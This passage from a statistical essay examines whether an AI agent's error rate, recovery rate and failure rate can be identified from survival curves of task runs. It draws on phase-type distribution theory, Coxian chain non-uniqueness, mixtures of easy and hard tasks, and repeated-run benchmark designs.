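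Dividing q by k adds (k − 1)(r + b)/(qb) steps to the mean time, and doubling r adds r/(qb). Dividing q by k is therefore better than doubling r when k − 1 is larger than r/(r + b), the repair probability. For example, cutting q by a third means k = 1.5, which beats doubling r only if the agent repairs fewer than half of its errors. The repair probability ranges from 0 to about 94% within the identified set, so the curve can't determine which change is better.

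Kasy's (2016) *Partial Identification, Distributional Preferences, and the Welfare Ranking of Policies* describes the same situation in economics, where data that only partially identify the effects of policies determine the ranking of some pairs of policies but not others. To rank the remaining pair here, the evaluator needs to know the ratio of r to b, but not either rate on its own. Heckman credits Marschak with the observation that different decisions need different parameters, and that for some decisions a ratio is enough.

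An evaluator can use the survival curve to predict the effect of adding a fixed amount to r without knowing which agent produced the curve. Suppose a checking tool repairs some errors that the agent would otherwise have carried into the next step, and so adds 0.05 to r. For A, B and C alike, the sum q + r + b rises to 0.38 and the product qb stays the same. The mean time to failure becomes 0.38/0.0015 = 253 steps, and the evaluator can calculate the whole new survival curve. Doubling r would affect the three agents differently, because it adds 0.25 for A, 0.17 for B and nothing for C.

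Heckman stresses that forecasting the effect of a new policy requires both knowing the structural parameters and being able to link the policy to them. An evaluator who knows all three of an agent's rates therefore also needs to know which ones a change would affect and by how much. More frequent checking, for instance, might raise r but also introduce new errors.

### Whether survival depends mainly on recovery

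Wang and colleagues conclude from their illustration that long-run survival in the three-state model depends mainly on the recovery rate. In one sense, this is true at the rates they use, which are agent A's. Without recovery, A would last 0.08/0.0015 = 53 steps on average instead of 220, so recovery accounts for about three quarters of its survival time. Recovery accounts for about half of B's survival time, since B would last 107 steps without it, and for none of C's. Because all three agents have the same survival curve, no one could confirm this conclusion for a real agent from such a curve.

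The statement also doesn't mean that recovery is the best rate to improve. Wang and colleagues vary only r, so their illustration doesn't compare it with q or b. At their values, halving q raises A's mean time to 420 steps, while doubling r raises it to 387. For small changes, cutting q by 1% lengthens the mean time by about 0.9%, and raising r by 1% lengthens it by about 0.8%. Cutting q has the larger effect for any agent in this model whose errors can become fatal, because its effect is proportional to r + b and the effect of raising r is proportional to r.

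### Narrowing the set with outside knowledge

An evaluator who knows one of the rates from another source can often narrow the set considerably. If b is 0.05, then q = 0.0015/0.05 = 0.03 and r = 0.25, which leaves only agent A. A rough value also helps. If b lies between 0.02 and 0.10, then q lies between 0.015 and 0.075, and r between 0.215 and 0.2525. The range for r is much tighter because r hardly changes near the middle of the set, where a rise in q roughly offsets the fall in b. Where errors become fatal only through irreversible actions, such as deleting files, an evaluator might estimate b roughly from how often the agent takes such actions.

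A bound on q is useful mainly if it is two-sided. Knowing that q is at least 0.01 excludes C but leaves agents with q close to 0.3254, which, like C, hardly ever repair an error. If q lies between 0.01 and 0.15, r must be at least 0.17 and the repair probability at least 53%. Doubling r is then better than cutting q by a third for every remaining agent, though only barely at q = 0.01, where doubling r gives 333 steps and cutting q gives 327.

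A lower bound on error frequency is easier to establish than an upper bound, because counts of visible errors miss the hidden ones. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) examined 619 failed runs of agents that operate a computer through its screen. The error eventually became explicit in 602 of them, but in 60% of those the evidence first appeared at the final step.

Knowing the repair probability exactly doesn't quite identify the rates. If it is five sixths, the survival curve is consistent with both agent A and an agent with q = 0.30, r = 0.025 and b = 0.005. The second agent errs on nearly a third of its clean steps, and its median repair takes 23 steps, compared with 2 for A. Even a rough estimate of repair time would distinguish them. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, found a median of two steps on desktop tasks, the same as A's. In their study, language models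 marked errors and repairs in 1,259 agent runs, and three researchers checked every mark.

These figures come from other agents and other tasks, so an evaluator who uses them must assume that they carry over. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" states that "the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." The weakest assumption here is that the agent sometimes repairs an error. This is hard to doubt for coding agents, since *Failure as a Process* reports that 71% of their successful runs recovered from at least one error. But the assumption excludes only agents that never repair anything. Agents arbitrarily close to C remain, so the bounds on the rates don't change.

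A stronger assumption would be that the agent's repair probability matches a published one. For the choice between doubling r and cutting q by a third, all that matters is whether the agent repairs more than half of its errors, and the published figures fall on both sides:

- Duan and colleagues found that agents repaired 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. On the desktop tasks, the share was 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 65.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These shares probably understate the repair probability, because some errors were still open when the recording ended.
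- *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* reports that 69.5% of runs with a first mistake never went on to solve the task, which leaves 30.5% that did.
- *SecondChance* (2026) had agents continue from points at which an error had already occurred. The best model completed 16% of the recoveries unaided and 27% with a repair plan. The test includes 15 starting points where a fix is provably impossible and 57 where nobody knows of one.

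The studies also differ in what they count as recovery. Duan and colleagues count the repair of a single error, even if the run later fails. *SecondChance* separates correcting an error from completing the recovery. On one set of function-calling tasks, GPT-6.1-sol corrected 43% of the errors but completed 19% of the recoveries. A return to the clean state in the chain is closer to a completed recovery, so the share of errors corrected may overstate the repair probability.

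Manski argues against using Occam's razor to choose among hypotheses that fit the data. He knows of no serious grounds for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true or that choosing them leads to better decisions. An evaluator with no trustworthy figure who chose the simplest agent that fits the curve would choose C, which needs no recovery rate, and would conclude that doubling r is pointless.

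He recommends keeping every possibility the evidence allows and choosing an action that does reasonably well across them. One criterion he discusses is minimax regret. The regret of an action is the difference between its result and the best result available in the same circumstances, and the criterion picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Across the whole identified set, the largest regret from doubling r is 108 steps, which occurs if the agent is C. The largest regret from cutting q by a third is 73 steps, which occurs if q is about 0.055, so the criterion favours cutting q. If the evaluator learns that q lies between 0.01 and 0.15, doubling r becomes the better choice for every remaining agent, even though the possible error rates still differ by up to a factor of 15.

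## Why different hidden chains produce the same distribution of failure times

Agents A, B and C have the same distribution of failure times, although B errs on 15% of its clean steps and C never repairs an error. The same problem arises in models of hospital stays, queues and machine breakdowns, which assume that a patient, customer or machine passes through hidden stages. The data often include only the time the process ended. The theory of these models explains why several hidden chains can fit the same end times, and when one can still infer from those times that a process went back to an earlier stage.

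### Phase-type distributions

A phase-type distribution is the distribution of the time a finite Markov chain takes to reach an absorbing state. Any chain that produces the distribution is called a representation of it.

In discrete time the chain moves once per step. Suppose it has n working states, meaning states other than failure. A row vector α holds the probabilities of starting in each working state, an n × n matrix T holds the probabilities of moving between them, and a column vector v holds the probability of failing from each one. Then

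P(failure on step k) = α T^(k−1) v.

For agent A, α = (1, 0), T has rows (0.97, 0.03) and (0.25, 0.70), and v = (0, 0.05). After two steps the working states have probabilities αT² = (0.9484, 0.0501), so the chance of failing on step 3 is 0.0501 × 0.05 = 0.002505, as before.

In continuous time the chain can move at any moment, so rates replace probabilities. A rate of 0.5 per day means an average wait of two days. The off-diagonal entries of the matrix G are the rates of moving between working states, and each diagonal entry is minus the total rate of leaving that state. If v now holds the rates of failure, the failure time has density α exp(Gt) v.

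*A Non-convex Optimization Approach of Searching Algebraic Degree Phase-type Representations* (Liu, Yao and Zhang, 2024) proves that subtracting 1 from every diagonal entry of T gives the rate matrix of a continuous-time chain with the same number of states. The reverse step works only if the total rate of leaving each state is at most 1, since a probability can't exceed 1. Agent A's rate matrix has the rows (−0.03, 0.03) and (0.25, −0.30).

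A general representation with n working states has n² + n parameters, counting n² matrix entries and n starting probabilities. The distribution has only 2n − 1 degrees of freedom, a count that Rizk, Burke and Walsh (2019), in *On the Non-uniqueness of Representations of Coxian Phase-Type Distributions*, credit to Cumani (1982). The recurrence for pass rates gives the same count, because its n weights and the first n points determine the survival curve, and the first point is always 1. Two working states give 6 parameters and 3 degrees of freedom, while ten give 110 and 19.

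The three-state chain's assumptions reduce its parameters to three rates. But one of those assumptions, that a clean run cannot fail, also fixes the chance of failing on step 1 at zero, so the distribution has only two numbers left to determine the three rates.

### Turning one chain into another

O'Cinneide studied the non-uniqueness of representations in 1989. According to Rizk and colleagues, he asked whether one chain can give the same distribution from two different starts, and whether one chain can produce every distribution that another produces. Telek and Horváth (2007) treated the same questions more directly, and Rizk and colleagues adapted their proof. The resulting theorem concerns non-redundant representations, in which every eigenvalue of the matrix contributes to the distribution. (The eigenvalues of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks certain vectors.)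 Two non-redundant representations of the same size have the same distribution exactly when an invertible matrix M, with rows that sum to one, satisfies

α′ = αM, T′ = M⁻¹TM and v′ = M⁻¹v.

One direction takes a line of algebra. The power T′^(k−1) equals M⁻¹T^(k−1)M, so

α′ T′^(k−1) v′ = αM · M⁻¹T^(k−1)M · M⁻¹v = α T^(k−1) v,

and M drops out at every k. For the other direction, Rizk and colleagues show that two equal distributions force the two matrices to have the same eigenvalues in the same arrangement, from which they construct M. Their proof is for continuous time, but the argument carries over to steps.

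The matrix M that turns agent A into agent B has the rows (1, 0) and (−4, 5). The first row must be (1, 0) because both agents start clean. In the second row, the second entry must be 5 because v = Mv′ requires 0.05 = 5 × 0.01, and the first must then be −4 because the row sums to one. TM and MT′ are equal, since both have the rows (0.85, 0.15) and (−2.55, 3.5).

The rows of the inverse matrix are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2), so a run of B in its error state has the same future as a run of A that is clean with probability 0.8 and in error with probability 0.2. For example, such a run of A fails on the next step with probability 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, which is B's failure rate in its error state. B's errors are milder than A's but more common, so the mixture of futures is the same for both agents at every step.

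Any matrix with the rows (1, 0) and (1 − c, c) leaves the distribution of failure times unchanged. It multiplies the error rate by c, divides the failure rate by c and adjusts r so that the three rates still sum to 0.33. Setting c = 5 gives B, setting c = 0.154 gives C, and values from 0.154 to 10.8 give the whole identified set. At c = 0.1 the distribution is still the same, but r would be −0.173, so the new rates no longer describe a chain. Only the requirement that probabilities be non-negative bounds the set.

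Two representations can also differ in size. *A constructive proof of the phase-type characterization theorem* (Horváth and Telek, 2018) states a version of the theorem in which M is rectangular. This version guarantees that the two distributions agree if such an M exists, but not that such an M exists whenever they agree. If A made two types of error, wrong beliefs and broken files, with the same r and b for both, a chain with three working states would describe A more fully but have the same survival curve as the chain with two.

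### Fits that agree on the data and disagree on the chain

A distribution may not determine a unique chain, even when the chain has exactly as many parameters as the distribution has degrees of freedom. Rizk and colleagues tested this on Coxian chains, which run in continuous time and have no loops. The process starts in phase 1, and from each phase it either moves to the next, at rate λ, or exits, at rate μ. A chain with n phases has n − 1 forward rates and n exit rates, for a total of 2n − 1 parameters. Health researchers fit these chains to lengths of hospital stay and interpret the phases as stages of care or illness.

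Rizk and colleagues simulated 5,000 observations from a three-phase chain with λ₁ = 0.55, μ₁ = 0.003, λ₂ = 0.05, μ₂ = 0.15 and μ₃ = 0.1, then fitted a three-phase chain to them by maximum likelihood from ten starting points. The fits converged to two different sets of rates with the same log-likelihood, −15924.19.

| | First fit | Second fit |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁ | 0.570 | 0.170 |
| μ₁ | 0.001 | 0.001 |
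| λ₂ | 0.029 | 0.096 |
| μ₂ | 0.143 | 0.474 |
| μ₃ | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Mean time in phase 1 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Mean time in phase 2 | 5.82 | 1.75 |
| Mean time in phase 3 | 10.98 | 10.98 |

In the first fit, a short phase comes before a longer one, and in the second the order is reversed. A doctor might read the first as brief triage followed by treatment and the second as treatment followed by a brief discharge. The first fit is close to the rates used in the simulation, but the second fits the 5,000 durations equally well. The matrix M that connects them has rows (1, 0, 0), (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

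The exit rate from phase 1, μ₁, is the same in both fits, and Rizk and colleagues prove that it always will be. The process always starts in phase 1, so μ₁ is the density of the exit time at zero, which every representation of the distribution must reproduce.

The mean times are also the same in both fits, apart from their order, because equivalent chains have the same eigenvalues. The rate matrix of a Coxian chain is triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, and each diagonal entry is −1 divided by the mean time in that phase. Rizk and colleagues also prove that two equivalent chains with the times in the same order are identical, so a Coxian chain with n phases has at most n! representations, one for each order.

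Their algorithm needs one fitted chain and then checks every order.

1. Put the diagonal entries in a new order.
2. Find the first forward rate from the fact that μ₁ does not change.
3. Find the other n − 2 forward rates by requiring the first n − 2 moments (the mean, the mean square and so on) to match those of the fitted chain.
4. Keep the result only if every forward rate is positive and no exit rate is negative.

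The last check matters because researchers sometimes sort the phases by duration after fitting. Rizk and colleagues warn that this can produce a chain that doesn't fit the data, since some orders would need negative rates. Refitting from many starting points is the usual alternative, but it can miss valid orders. The algorithm's computation grows with n!, though Rizk and colleagues note that applications rarely need ten phases.

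In their first example all six orders of three phases are valid:

| Mean time in phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | λ₁ | λ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.7 | 38.6 | 1 | 0.211 |
| 38.6 | 1.0 | 4.7 | 0.0241 | 0.941 |
| 4.7 | 38.6 | 1.0 | 0.212 | 0.0175 |
| 4.7 | 1.0 | 38.6 | 0.212 | 0.993 |
| 1.0 | 38.6 | 4.7 | 1 | 0.0227 |
| 38.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0241 | 0.154 |

The published table gives 1 for the last phase in the fifth row, which must be a misprint for 4.7, because the total rate of leaving that phase is 0.2138 and 1/0.2138 is 4.7. The example has so many representations because early exits are rare. In the first row, 98.5% of runs reach phase 3, so the total time is nearly always the sum of three waits, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

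In the second example, which uses the simulated data, the algorithm finds only the two fitted chains. There are no others because the mean total time is about 9.4, and only 17% of runs reach the phase that lasts 10.98 on average. If that phase came first or second, nearly every run would enter it and the mean would exceed 10.98.

The last example has four phases, with total leaving rates of 1, 0.447, 0.446 and 0.151 and forward rates of 0.965, 0.435 and 0.120. Rizk and colleagues report that it has only one representation, but at the printed rates it has a second. Two neighbouring phases can be swapped without changing the distribution of failure times if the exit rate in the earlier position and the product of the two forward rates stay the same, and no rate becomes negative. Swapping the two middle phases gives forward rates of 0.446 − 0.012 = 0.434 and 0.435 × 0.120/0.434 = 0.1203, and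 every exit rate stays positive. The swap makes no practical difference, because the two phases last 2.237 and 2.242 time units on average.

Without recovery, then, only finitely many chains produce the same distribution of failure times. In the three-state chain with r = 0, exactly one other agent has the same distribution as Agent C. That agent has q and b exchanged, so it errs on about a third of its clean steps and then carries each error for about 217 steps until it becomes fatal. Allowing recovery adds a parameter to the chain but no degree of freedom to the distribution, so the two isolated points become a continuous range that includes A and B.

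### When recovery leaves a mark

C has no recovery but has the same survival curve as A, so that curve can't prove that A ever repairs an error. Some chains with recovery do have survival curves that no chain without recovery can match, and the eigenvalues of T show which chains these are.

A survival curve is usually a weighted sum of the eigenvalues of T, each raised to the Nth power. For A, the eigenvalues are 0.9954 and 0.6746, and the curve is 1.014 × 0.9954^N − 0.014 × 0.6746^N. If a chain has no loops, meaning that it never returns to a state it has left, we can number its states so that every move goes to a higher number. T is then triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. These are the probabilities of staying in each state for another step, so they are real numbers between 0 and 1. Every chain that produces a given curve must have the eigenvalues that appear in the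 curve, so a negative or complex eigenvalue there proves that the hidden chain has a loop, however many states it has.

In the three-state chain, the product of the two eigenvalues is

(1 − q)(1 − r − b) − qr.

The first term is the probability of staying in the clean state times that of staying in the error state, and the second is the probability of an error times that of a recovery. The product of the eigenvalues is negative when the second term is larger than the first, which simplifies to r > (1 − q)(1 − b). A's recovery rate would have to exceed 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.92, but it is 0.25. The eigenvalues are always real here because they are (2 − σ ± √(σ² − 4qb))/2 and σ is at least q + b, so σ² is at least 4qb.

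An agent with q = 0.2, r = 0.9 and b = 0.05 passes the threshold of 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The product of its eigenvalues is 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.14, and the eigenvalues are 0.991 and −0.141. The curve also gives a lower bound on how fast the agent recovers. Every agent with the same curve has the same product, so its rates satisfy

r = 0.14 + (1 − q)(1 − b).

The last term can't be negative, so r must be at least 0.14. r equals 0.14 for an agent with q = 1 and b = 0.01, which makes an error on every clean step. The highest possible value of r is 0.933, at q = 0.15.

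Whether failure times can reveal recovery depends on whether the chain runs in discrete steps or continuous time. Subtracting 1 from this agent's eigenvalues gives the eigenvalues of its rate matrix, −0.009 and −1.141. A continuous-time chain without recovery could have these eigenvalues because a state can have a leaving rate of 1.141, but in discrete time that state would need a 114% chance of leaving on a single step, which is impossible. In continuous time, two working states always have real eigenvalues, and failure times can never reveal recovery between them.

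The negative eigenvalue is also hard to detect in data. In a chain with two working states, it makes the hazard higher on step 2, the first step on which a run can fail, than in the long run. For this agent the hazard is 1.00% on step 2, then 0.859%, 0.879% and 0.876% on the next three steps, close to its long-run value. For agent A, by contrast, it rises from 0.15% to 0.46%. An evaluator would need roughly 26,000 runs for the estimated eigenvalue to be two standard errors below zero, about twenty times as many as Duan and colleagues labelled.

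Few agents are likely to show the mark, which requires r > (1 − q)(1 − b). Duan and colleagues found that repairs on desktop tasks took a median of two steps, which implies that an agent leaves the error state on fewer than half of the steps it spends there, so r + b is below 0.5. The condition then holds only if q is above 0.5, which means the agent would have to err on more than half of its clean steps.

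Even a clear negative estimate depends on knowing that there are two working states. A chain with one state per step and no loops can reproduce the first N points of any survival curve. In state k it fails with the hazard of step k, and otherwise it moves to state k + 1. For the agent above, five such states, the last with a constant hazard of 0.876%, match the hazard at every step to within 0.001 percentage points. An exact curve of unlimited length would rule this chain out, but real data of any size would not. The conclusion that the agent recovers from errors therefore rests partly on the assumption that it has few hidden states.

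Complex eigenvalues need at least three working states. Suppose an agent plans, edits and tests in strict rotation and can fail only when it tests, with a 10% chance of permanent failure each time. Its hazard repeats the pattern 0, 0, 10%. The eigenvalues are the three cube roots of 0.9, two of which are complex. A finite chain without loops can't repeat this pattern forever, because it eventually settles in one state with a constant hazard. The loop here is the agent's working routine, not a repair, so an evaluator who found complex eigenvalues would still have to determine what the agent was returning to.

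### Canonical forms and the number of hidden states

O'Cinneide's *Characterization of phase-type distributions* (1990) gives the conditions under which a density is phase-type, meaning that it arises from some finite chain. As Horváth and Telek restate them, a density built from finitely many exponential terms is phase-type exactly when it is positive at all times after zero and a real eigenvalue governs its long-run decay, with no complex pair decaying equally slowly. These conditions are weak, and Liu and colleagues note that phase-type distributions can approximate any distribution of non-negative times arbitrarily closely. A good fit of a hidden chain to an agent's failure times is therefore poor evidence that the agent has those hidden states.

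The same theorem holds in discrete time with slightly different conditions. *The algebraic construction of phase type distributions* (1991) shows that the continuous-time result follows from the discrete one and gives an algorithm that builds a chain from any distribution that satisfies the theorem's conditions.

In continuous time, it is known exactly when a distribution of failure times can only come from a hidden chain with a loop. Liu and colleagues credit O'Cinneide with proving that every phase-type distribution with only real eigenvalues has a triangular representation, which means a chain without loops can produce it, though that chain may need more states than the original.

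Researchers deal with the many representations of a distribution by agreeing on a canonical form, one standard chain for each distribution. Cumani (1982) showed how to turn any chain without loops into a standard one whose phases follow each other in a line. For chains with loops the results are less complete:

- Mocanu and Commault (1999) extended the loop-free distributions to what they call monocyclic ones, and showed that every phase-type distribution is a mixture of these.
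- He and Zhang, in *A Note on Unicyclic Representations of Phase Type Distributions*, disproved the conjecture that every chain has an equivalent of the same size in unicyclic form. The conjecture does hold for chains with three phases.
- Buchholz and Kriege note that canonical forms are known only for some classes of distribution.

A canonical form removes the ambiguity by choosing, by convention, one chain to represent all those with the same distribution of failure times. Software that converts fitted chains to the loop-free form would report C's rates for A, including a recovery rate of zero. Those rates can be used to simulate A's failure times, but they are wrong as a description of A.

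The number of hidden states is as uncertain as the rates. Liu and colleagues distinguish the order of a distribution, the smallest number of working states that can produce it, from its algebraic degree, the number of eigenvalues that appear in it. The order is never smaller than the degree, but it can be much larger. In Horváth and Telek's construction, a pair of complex eigenvalues requires a ring of states. Longer-lasting oscillations need larger rings, because the time to go around a small ring varies so much that the oscillation soon dies out. The ring's size depends on the ratio of the pair's imaginary part to the gap between its real part and the dominant eigenvalue. A ratio of 1 requires 4 states and a ratio of 10 requires 32, although either pair adds only 2 to the degree.

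O'Cinneide used geometric methods to find a lower bound on the order, but no general method exists for computing the order itself. Liu and colleagues give a condition for the order to equal the degree and turn it into a minimisation problem. If their algorithm reaches a minimum of zero, it has found a chain whose size equals the degree. If it stops above zero, such a chain may still exist, because the algorithm can get stuck before it reaches the minimum. The survey *Phase-type distributions and representations* (2003) shows that finding representations is essentially the same as an unsolved problem in control theory, the search for a system with non-negative entries that produces a given response.

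Researchers fit a model with one phase, then two, and so on until the fit stops improving much, usually judged by the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. This finds the number of states needed to describe the data, which can differ from the number the process has. Agent A's second eigenvalue has a weight of only 0.014 in its survival curve, so with a modest number of runs the procedure would probably stop at one working state and miss the error state.

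### Rates that change during a run

An agent's rates might change during a run, for instance because a long history of earlier steps makes it more error-prone. Baltazar-Larios and Quintos (2025), in *Parameter Estimation for Time-Scaled Inhomogeneous Phase-Type Distributions from Discrete Observations*, study the simplest case, in which all the rates change by the same factor. The rate matrix at time t is h(t)G, where G is fixed and h is a scaling function with an unknown parameter β.

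They prove that the scaling and the baseline matrix G can be told apart exactly when no two values of β give scaling functions that differ only by a constant factor. The condition fails for h(t) = βt, because doubling β has the same effect as doubling every entry of G. It holds for h(t) = t^β, because each β gives a differently shaped function.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator knows the rate matrix at every time. The paper's method estimates this matrix from data in which researchers observed the state itself at irregular intervals, such as the stage of disease in heart-transplant patients at successive check-ups. Failure times contain much less information. If M turns one baseline matrix into another, it still does so when both are multiplied by the same factor, so the two chains keep the same survival curve whatever the scaling. For example, if all rates double after step 50, A's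 become 0.06, 0.50 and 0.10, and B's become 0.30, 0.34 and 0.02. Both sets sum to 0.66 and have qb = 0.006, so A and B remain indistinguishable.

Letting the rates change over time adds another ambiguity. Baltazar-Larios and Quintos point out that a Weibull time is an exponential time with the time scale transformed. Rescaling time can also produce any smooth survival curve if the scaling function can take any shape, so one working state is enough. The Weibull curve that Ord now accepts for METR's data could therefore come from an agent with no error state, whose single hazard falls as tasks get longer.

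## Recovery or a mixture of easy and hard tasks

The clean-finish curve identifies q, r and b only if every task has the same three rates, but real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. If the rates can differ between tasks, an agent that never repairs an error can have exactly the same clean-finish curve as the agent in the running example, which repairs five errors in six.

### The same curve without recovery

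Because the clean-finish curve obeys a two-term recurrence, it is a weighted sum of powers of the chain's two eigenvalues, λ₁ = 0.9954 and λ₂ = 0.6746:

C_N = w·λ₁^N + (1 − w)·λ₂^N

One step gives C_1 = 1 − q, which determines the weight:

w = (1 − q − λ₂)/(λ₁ − λ₂) = (0.97 − 0.6746)/(0.9954 − 0.6746) = 0.921

An agent that errs on 0.46% of its steps and never repairs an error finishes N steps clean with probability 0.9954^N. At an error rate of 32.5%, that probability is 0.6746^N. If a non-recovering agent has the lower error rate on 92.1% of tasks and the higher one on the other 7.9%, its clean-finish curve equals that of the agent in the running example at every task length.

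This works only if w and both error rates are valid probabilities. The eigenvalues are the roots of (x − 1 + q)(x − 1 + r + b) − qr. At x = 1 − q this expression equals −qr, which is never positive, so 1 − q lies between the eigenvalues and w lies between 0 and 1. The larger eigenvalue is always between 0 and 1. The smaller one is negative if r > (1 − q)(1 − b), the threshold from the eigenvalue test for loops, and the hard tasks would have an error rate above 100%. The mixture therefore exists exactly when both eigenvalues are non-negative.

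The agent with q = 0.2, r = 0.9 and b = 0.05 is clean in 80% of runs after one step and in 82% after two. Without recovery, the share of clean runs can never rise, whatever the mix of tasks.

The equivalence also holds in the other direction. Let an agent without recovery have error rates e₁ and e₂ on two kinds of task, with an average of q. A chain with recovery has the same clean-finish curve if

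b = e₁e₂/q and r = (q − e₁)(e₂ − q)/q,

and neither rate can be negative. If half the tasks have an error rate of 1% and half 5%, then q = 0.03, b = 0.0167 and r = 0.0133. An evaluator who fitted the three-state chain would report that the agent repairs 44% of its errors, when in fact it repairs none.

### Miranda's test for recovery

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that language models which generate text one token at a time accumulate errors. His formula gives the chance that an output of T tokens is fully correct as (1 − e)^T, where e is the chance of an error on each token and errors are not repaired. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether its assumptions hold for a model that works with a verifier. For example, the type-checker of the proof language Lean can reject a bad step and let the model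 try again.

Miranda's post proposes an experiment but reports no results. The experiment would fit two models to success-versus-length curves: the geometric model (1 − e)^T, and a chain with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of recovery per step. If the two-state chain fits better, Miranda would reject the geometric model for such systems and study how verifiers help, rather than abandon this type of language model.

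The two-state chain is the three-state chain with b = 0. With q = 0.03 and r = 0.25, its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.72, and the share of runs on track is

C_N = 0.893 + 0.107 × 0.72^N.

An agent that never recovers would produce the same curve if it never failed on 89.3% of tasks and had a 28% chance of failing at each step on the rest. Recovery and a mixture of easy and hard tasks fit any set of pass rates equally well, so a better fit for the two-state chain is not evidence of recovery in particular.

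A better fit by the two-state chain refutes the geometric model, in which errors are identical, independent and unrecoverable. The comparison needs a penalty for the chain's extra parameter or a test on new data, because the chain includes the geometric model as the case r = 0 and so can't fit worse. The mixture violates the geometric model's assumptions too, because pooling easy and hard tasks makes the steps dependent. In the running example's mixture, hard tasks make up 7.9% of runs at the start but only about 0.2% of the runs still clean after ten steps. A clean start therefore predicts further clean steps, although no error affects a later one.

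The test can also miss recovery. Miranda's T is the length of the output that the model is asked to produce. If rejected attempts don't count towards T, the curve is work-indexed and stays exactly geometric even with recovery.

A more direct experiment would run the same model on the same tasks with and without the verifier. The mix of tasks would be the same in both conditions, so it could not explain a difference between the two curves.

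### State dependence and heterogeneity

Economists have the same problem with unemployment data. People who have been out of work are more likely to be out of work later. This may be because unemployment damages their prospects (state dependence) or because their prospects were worse from the start (heterogeneity). Heckman set out the problem in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981). In an agent's run, state dependence means that an open error changes what is likely to happen on the next step, and heterogeneity means that some tasks are harder than others. SWE-agent's lower success rate after a failed edit could come from either.

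Elbers and Ridder (1982), in *True and Spurious Duration Dependence*, showed that data on durations can sometimes distinguish a hazard that changes over time from unobserved differences between people. In their model, a person's hazard is the product of a function of time, a function of observed characteristics and an unobserved personal factor. The durations identify all three, up to scale, if the observed characteristics affect the hazard and the personal factor is independent of them and has a finite mean. For example, suppose one group starts with twice the hazard of another. If people within each group have the same personal factor, the ratio of the hazards stays at two. If the factor varies, the high-risk group loses its most vulnerable members sooner, and the ratio drops below two.

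An evaluator could compare groups of tasks in the same way, but the theorem doesn't directly apply to agents that recover. Doubling q in the running chain doubles the clean-finish hazard on the first step but raises it by only 85% in the long run. A recovering agent's outcomes on identical tasks would therefore look as if the tasks differed.

### What the survival curve can rule out

Suppose first that every error by the non-recovering agent ends the run immediately. Its survival curve then equals its clean-finish curve, and its hazard falls as the hard tasks drop out. The running agent's survival hazard rises instead. A mixture of tasks with constant hazards cannot have a rising hazard, so observing this rise would rule out the mixture.

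The exclusion depends on errors being fatal at once. If an open error has a 5% chance per step of becoming fatal in the mixture too, then in both cases

S_{N+1} = S_N − b(S_N − C_N),

since S_N − C_N is the share of runs with an open error. This formula does not contain r. The two agents have the same b and the same C_N, so they also have the same survival curve, rising hazard included. An evaluator with both curves still could not tell whether the agent ever repairs anything.

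### Running each task twice

Repeated runs of the same task distinguish the two agents. If all tasks are alike, the outcome of one run doesn't help predict the next, but if some tasks are hard, a failure on one run makes a failure on the next more likely. The table gives the results for pairs of ten-step runs, where success means finishing clean.

| Outcome of two runs | Recovery, identical tasks | Easy and hard tasks, no recovery |
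|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 77.6% | 84.0% |
| One succeeds | 21.0% | 8.2% |
| Both fail | 1.4% | 7.8% |

Single runs succeed 88.1% of the time in both cases. If every task had that success probability, two independent runs would both succeed on 0.881² = 77.6% of tasks. In the mixture, easy tasks succeed 95.5% of the time and hard ones 2.0%, so both runs succeed on 0.921 × 0.955² + 0.079 × 0.020² = 84.0% of tasks. The gap of 6.4 percentage points is the variance of the success probability across tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that this variance equals the covariance between the outcomes of two runs of the same task.

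With 100 tasks, an evaluator would expect about 21 split pairs under recovery and 8 under the mixture, which is usually enough to tell them apart. Repeating each task more often does not make up for having too few tasks, because a sample of 20 tasks has a 19% chance of containing no hard task.

If there are more than two runs per task, the evaluator should average over pairs of different runs, so that a task with c successes in n runs contributes c(c − 1)/(n(n − 1)). Milletarì and Kundu show that squaring the observed success rate instead gives an estimate that is too high on average. In this comparison, that would make tasks appear to differ when they don't. For example, with one success in two runs, the squared rate is 0.25, but the correct contribution is zero.

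Real agents probably both repair errors and face tasks of unequal difficulty. Repeated runs can help here too if the evaluator also doubles the task length. For any single task with constant rates and no recovery, the chance of finishing 2N steps clean is the square of the chance of finishing N steps clean. Averaged over any mix of such tasks, a 20-step run therefore succeeds exactly as often as two 10-step runs of the same task both succeed. With recovery, 20-step runs succeed more often, and the difference equals the share of runs that have an open error at step 10 but are clean at step 20. For the running agent, this share is 84.0% − 77.6% = 6.4%. The method requires the rates to stay constant as tasks get longer, which Mittal's results make doubtful.

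It also assumes that error rates differ between tasks but not between runs of the same task. Suppose that, on every task, an agent starts 7.9% of its runs with a bad plan, which raises its error rate to 32.5%. Two runs of one task are then independent, and the probability that both succeed is 77.6%, the same as under recovery. This agent never repairs an error, yet outcomes alone can't distinguish it from the agent in the running example, even with unlimited repetitions at every length.

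### What repeated-run benchmarks show

There is strong evidence that tasks differ in difficulty. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) analysed data in which two open-weight models each attempted the same 500 SWE-bench software tasks ten times. Laguna-XS.2 had both successes and failures on 40.6% of the tasks, and Qwen3.6-35B on 34.8%. If all tasks had the same chance of success, anywhere between 10% and 90%, at least 65% of them would show mixed results. The two models' success rates on individual tasks also had a correlation of 0.86, which there would be no reason to expect if the tasks were equally hard.

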